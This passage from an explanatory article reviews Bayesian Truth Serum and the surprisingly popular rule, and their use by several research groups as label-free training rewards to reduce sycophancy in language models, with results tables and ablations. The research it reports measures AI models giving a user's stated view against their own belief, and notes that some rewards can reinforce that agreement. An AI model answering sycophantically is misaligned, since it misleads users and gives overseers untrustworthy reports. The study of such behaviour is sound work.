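"False" earns more although fewer people chose it. The ten totals add up to zero, as they always do when the two parts have equal weight.

The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who holds an opinion should expect it to be a little more common than people without it would guess, and therefore more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how common each answer might be. It also assumes that their opinions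 are independent draws from the same population, and that people with different opinions reach different conclusions about that population. The person running the survey doesn't need to know the shared beliefs.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The same comparison can help find a correct answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The surprisingly popular rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted, which here is "no".

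To explain why this should work, Prelec and colleagues imagine that 60% of people would say yes in the real world and 90% would in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. If respondents know both figures but not which world they live in, their predictions of the yes vote fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. Confidence ratings can't replace the predictions, because two questions can have the same votes and confidence ratings but different correct answers.

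Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48%, but only 14% on general knowledge. The rule can't recover a fact that no respondent knows.

A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital, but expects people to say Sydney, is like the respondents who had heard of Harrisburg, so researchers have tried to apply the rule to machines. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) applied it to groups of classifiers. A classifier can't report what it expects other classifiers to answer, so Luo and Liu trained separate models to predict how many would agree with it.

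Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, replaced the prediction with a probability. For a question q and a possible answer r, the score is

P(r given q) / P(r given only a question mark).

A high ratio means the question makes the answer much more likely than it would otherwise be. Goel used the ratio to choose among the listed answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 7B was right 34% of the time when it chose the most probable answer and 58% when it chose the one with the highest ratio. Much of this gain may be unrelated to surprise, because adjusting the probabilities for answer length alone gave 54%. The ratio did badly where the correct answer was often "I have no comment". On questions about misinformation, for instance, accuracy fell from 75% to 8%.

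### Sixty-four responses as a crowd

Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's original score as a training reward. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from one model and treated them as the respondents. Each response contained some reasoning, an answer of true or false, and a prediction of the percentage of respondents who would answer "true". They computed the score from only these answers and predictions, so the training used no correct answers or human ratings.

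The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. If r is a response's reward, its advantage is

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Because the scores in a group add up to zero, any response with a positive score has a positive advantage.

The questions covered subjects such as science, world capitals and common myths, and each came with a user's stated opinion. The researchers used 800 questions for training, always with the opinion included, and kept 100 for the final test. In the test, they asked each question with and without the opinion and counted how often the answer changed.

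SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, changed its answers on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user's statement was present and fell by 2 percentage points without it. The test had only 100 questions, so the true rate after training could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and the researchers trained each version only once. Even so, the drop from 23 changed answers to 4 is too large to be explained by which questions were in the test.

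### What the proofs assume

Mytsyk and colleagues also prove several results about the reward, but to do so they have to treat the 64 responses as Prelec's independent respondents. They assume that training gave the model a belief about each question, represented as a probability w_k for each answer k. Each response's private opinion is drawn from these probabilities. Because the response has no access to the probabilities themselves, its opinion is evidence about what the other responses will be.

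They also assume that sycophancy is separable from belief. With probability λ, a response ignores its private opinion and gives the user's view. If the user's view is Sydney, the share of responses that say Sydney is then

(1 − λ) × w_Sydney + λ.

In support of this, they point to responses whose reasoning argues for one answer before the final line gives the opposite one.

Under these assumptions, a response scores highest when its prediction is honest, whatever answer it gives. In a large enough group, an honest answer also scores higher on average than a sycophantic one, even if many of the other responses are sycophantic. A group cannot beat the honest information score by agreeing in advance on another way of answering, though it can match that score if every response reverses its honest answer. If all the responses give the user's answer and confidently predict that all will, each scores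 zero, so training does not move the model away from total agreement.

Honesty has an advantage only on average across questions. Suppose all the predictions are close to 50%, and 90% of the model's private opinions match the user's view. Agreeing with the user earns an information score of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, while reporting the private opinion earns an average of 0.37. If only 10% of the private opinions match the user's view, agreeing earns −1.61 and honesty still averages 0.37. The reward can therefore encourage a model to agree with the user where it already mostly does, but it discourages agreement much more strongly where the model mostly disagrees. The researchers don't prove that training on this reward will lower λ.

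The results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that a user's remark can change what a model judges to be true. If so, separability is doubtful on factual questions. Mytsyk and colleagues treat w as fixed by the model's weights, the question and a short description of the model's role, but the prompt also contains the user's statement. If that statement changes most of the private opinions from "Canberra" to "Sydney", then "Sydney" is the honest answer, and the proofs give no reason to expect training to discourage it.

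### Labels, cost and other models

The researchers compared their reward with four ways of training SmolLM3 that use the correct answers. Fine-tuning on synthetic data teaches the model to give the correct answer whatever opinion the user states. Pinpoint tuning adjusts only the attention heads that seem responsible for sycophancy, and SMART trains on reasoning found by a search. The fourth method keeps the GRPO set-up but rewards correct answers. Before any of this training, SmolLM3 changed its answer on 23% of questions.

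| Method | Needs correct answers | Answers changed after training | Accuracy with the user's statement | Training cost (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | +13 points | 9.37 |
| GRPO, rewarding correct answers | Yes | 5% | +17 points | 6.85 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | 1% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | 3% | +19 points | 0.11 |
| SMART | Yes | 17% | no change | over 1.10 |

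Fine-tuning on synthetic data did best and used roughly one eightieth as much compute as the truth serum, which generates 64 responses for every question. Pinpoint tuning used just as little compute, but it lowered accuracy when the prompt also asked for a prediction. The top four methods differed by only a few questions out of 100, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences were significant.

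A training method that doesn't need correct answers is most useful on questions that nobody can answer, but all the questions in this experiment had known answers. A developer could also train on easy questions with synthetic data and hope that what the model learns carries over to hard ones. The experiment doesn't compare how well the two approaches work on hard questions.

The reward had much less effect on most other models. On the same true-or-false questions, the rate of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, which is within the noise. Qwen3 had changed only 10% of its answers to begin with, so it had less room to improve. The rate fell by 9 points in Phi-3, but the researchers had to pick that version of the model by hand, using the correct answers. They did this because their automatic rule chose a version that gave the same answer with and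 without the user's statement.

Results were better on a version of SYCON Bench in which the model must choose between two fixed answers on each of five turns. All five models held their position longer, by 0.18 turns (Qwen3) to 1.04 turns (Phi-3), and the improvement was statistically significant for three. But in two of the benchmark's three settings, a model that never varied its answer would also score well.

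### What the prediction contributes

Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3 on each part of the reward separately to find out which one mattered. They also tried three related rewards from research on surveys and crowdsourcing.

| Reward | Change in the rate of changed answers | Change in accuracy with the user's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts of the truth serum | −19 points | +13 points |
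| Information score only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 points | +14 points |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 points | −13 points |
| Randomized robust version | no change | −5 points |

Without the prediction score, the benefit disappeared and the model ended up giving one answer to almost everything. In an invented example, a model asked for Australia's capital says Sydney in 10% of its responses without the user's remark, and the remark makes 30% of responses follow the user whatever they would otherwise have said. The share that says Sydney is then 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.30, or 37%. If the model still predicts 10%, "Sydney" scores ln(0.37/0.10), or +1.31, and "Canberra" scores −0.36, so training rewards the sycophantic answer. If it predicts 45%, "Sydney" scores −0.20 and "Canberra" +0.14. If it predicts exactly 37%,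 both score zero.

The information score favours the honest answer only when the predictions overestimate the share of responses that will side with the user. The prediction score keeps the predictions from getting too far from the real share. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise briefly while the predictions improved. It did in four of the five runs that used some part of the truth serum, but this could be chance because each setup was run only once.

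The prediction score alone worked surprisingly well, even though it doesn't reward any particular answer. The researchers can't explain this, but they suggest two possibilities. The prompt tells the model that it will earn more for an answer that is more common than expected, and this instruction might itself discourage agreement with the user. Or responses that give the majority answer may also make better predictions, so rewarding predictions would indirectly reward the majority answer. If the majority usually resists the user, that would reduce sycophancy. A much simpler reward for agreeing with the majority might then do the same, though nobody has tried it against sycophancy.

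Peer Truth Serum uses answers without predictions. It rewards a response for matching another response chosen from the group, and the reward is larger if the answer they share has been rare. If R is the share of past responses to the question that gave this answer, a response scores 1/R − 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Suppose 20% of past responses were "false" and 30% of current ones are, with the rest "true". Answering "false" then scores 0.30/0.20 − 1, or +0.50 on average, while answering "true" scores 0.70/0.80 − 1, or about −0.13. The formula favors the answer that has become more common, and it isn't obvious from the formula why that should be the honest answer.

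The two robust versions have stronger guarantees of honesty in small groups, but neither reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy falls when rarer answers earn higher rewards, as they do in the truth serum and Peer Truth Serum but not in the robust versions. This fits the last three rows of the table but not the success of the prediction score alone. The robust versions also score each response against only two others, which makes their rewards much noisier, and that noise alone could explain why they failed.

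### Predicting samples and predicting approval

Mytsyk and colleagues prompt the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", not what percentage would approve of that answer, but they compute the reward by comparing the prediction with the model's own 64 responses. They treat the percentage of people as a stand-in for the percentage among the model's responses, and acknowledge that they haven't checked whether it is a good one.

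The mismatch could affect the proposed test if it is run after training. Training rewards the model for answering a question about people with a figure about itself, so its forecasts of what people think could become less accurate. A tester should measure the accuracy of those forecasts before and after training.

Replacing the prediction with a forecast of approval would bring the method closer to the test, but the method would lose its main advantage, which is that it can score predictions without outside data. The truth serum scores a prediction by counting the answers it has already collected. To score a forecast that a user will approve of "Sydney" with probability 0.80, a developer needs ratings from real users. The developer could use those ratings only to score the forecast, and not to reward the answer, but nobody seems to have trained a model this way.

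### When all the responses share a mistake

The people in Prelec's surveys know different things, but sixty-four responses from one model all come from the same training and may share the same error. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the reward would then preserve that error.

Using several models doesn't reliably solve this. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, took 25 responses from each of five open models on four sets of questions with two possible answers. They combined the responses by majority vote, by confidence and by the surprisingly popular rule, among other methods, and none consistently beat a single response. On 35 very hard expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But the individual models were right on only 10% to 28% of those questions, so almost any method that relied on them would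 have done badly.

The models also shared tendencies unrelated to knowledge. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance.

Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* found a similar weakness when four models judged 871 pieces of code review. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But the truth serum gave more realistic confidence levels, with calibration errors 21% to 32% lower.

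These studies used the rules to choose among finished answers, whereas Mytsyk and colleagues used a reward to change how a model answers. A reward could reduce sycophancy without adding knowledge, as long as the model already tends towards the right answer when left alone. Other training results also suggest that such rewards can restore lost honesty. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. Rewarding answers for how well they helped to predict one another, again without using known correct answers, recovered most of the lost truthfulness. The model that calculated the reward had only 0.135 billion parameters.

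Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models predicted what other models would say much better than they judged what was true. If the same holds for predicting people, the proposed test's forecast of approval would be more reliable than the model's best answer. The gap between the two would then be least trustworthy on hard questions, where a model may predict the popular answer accurately but be poor at identifying the right one.
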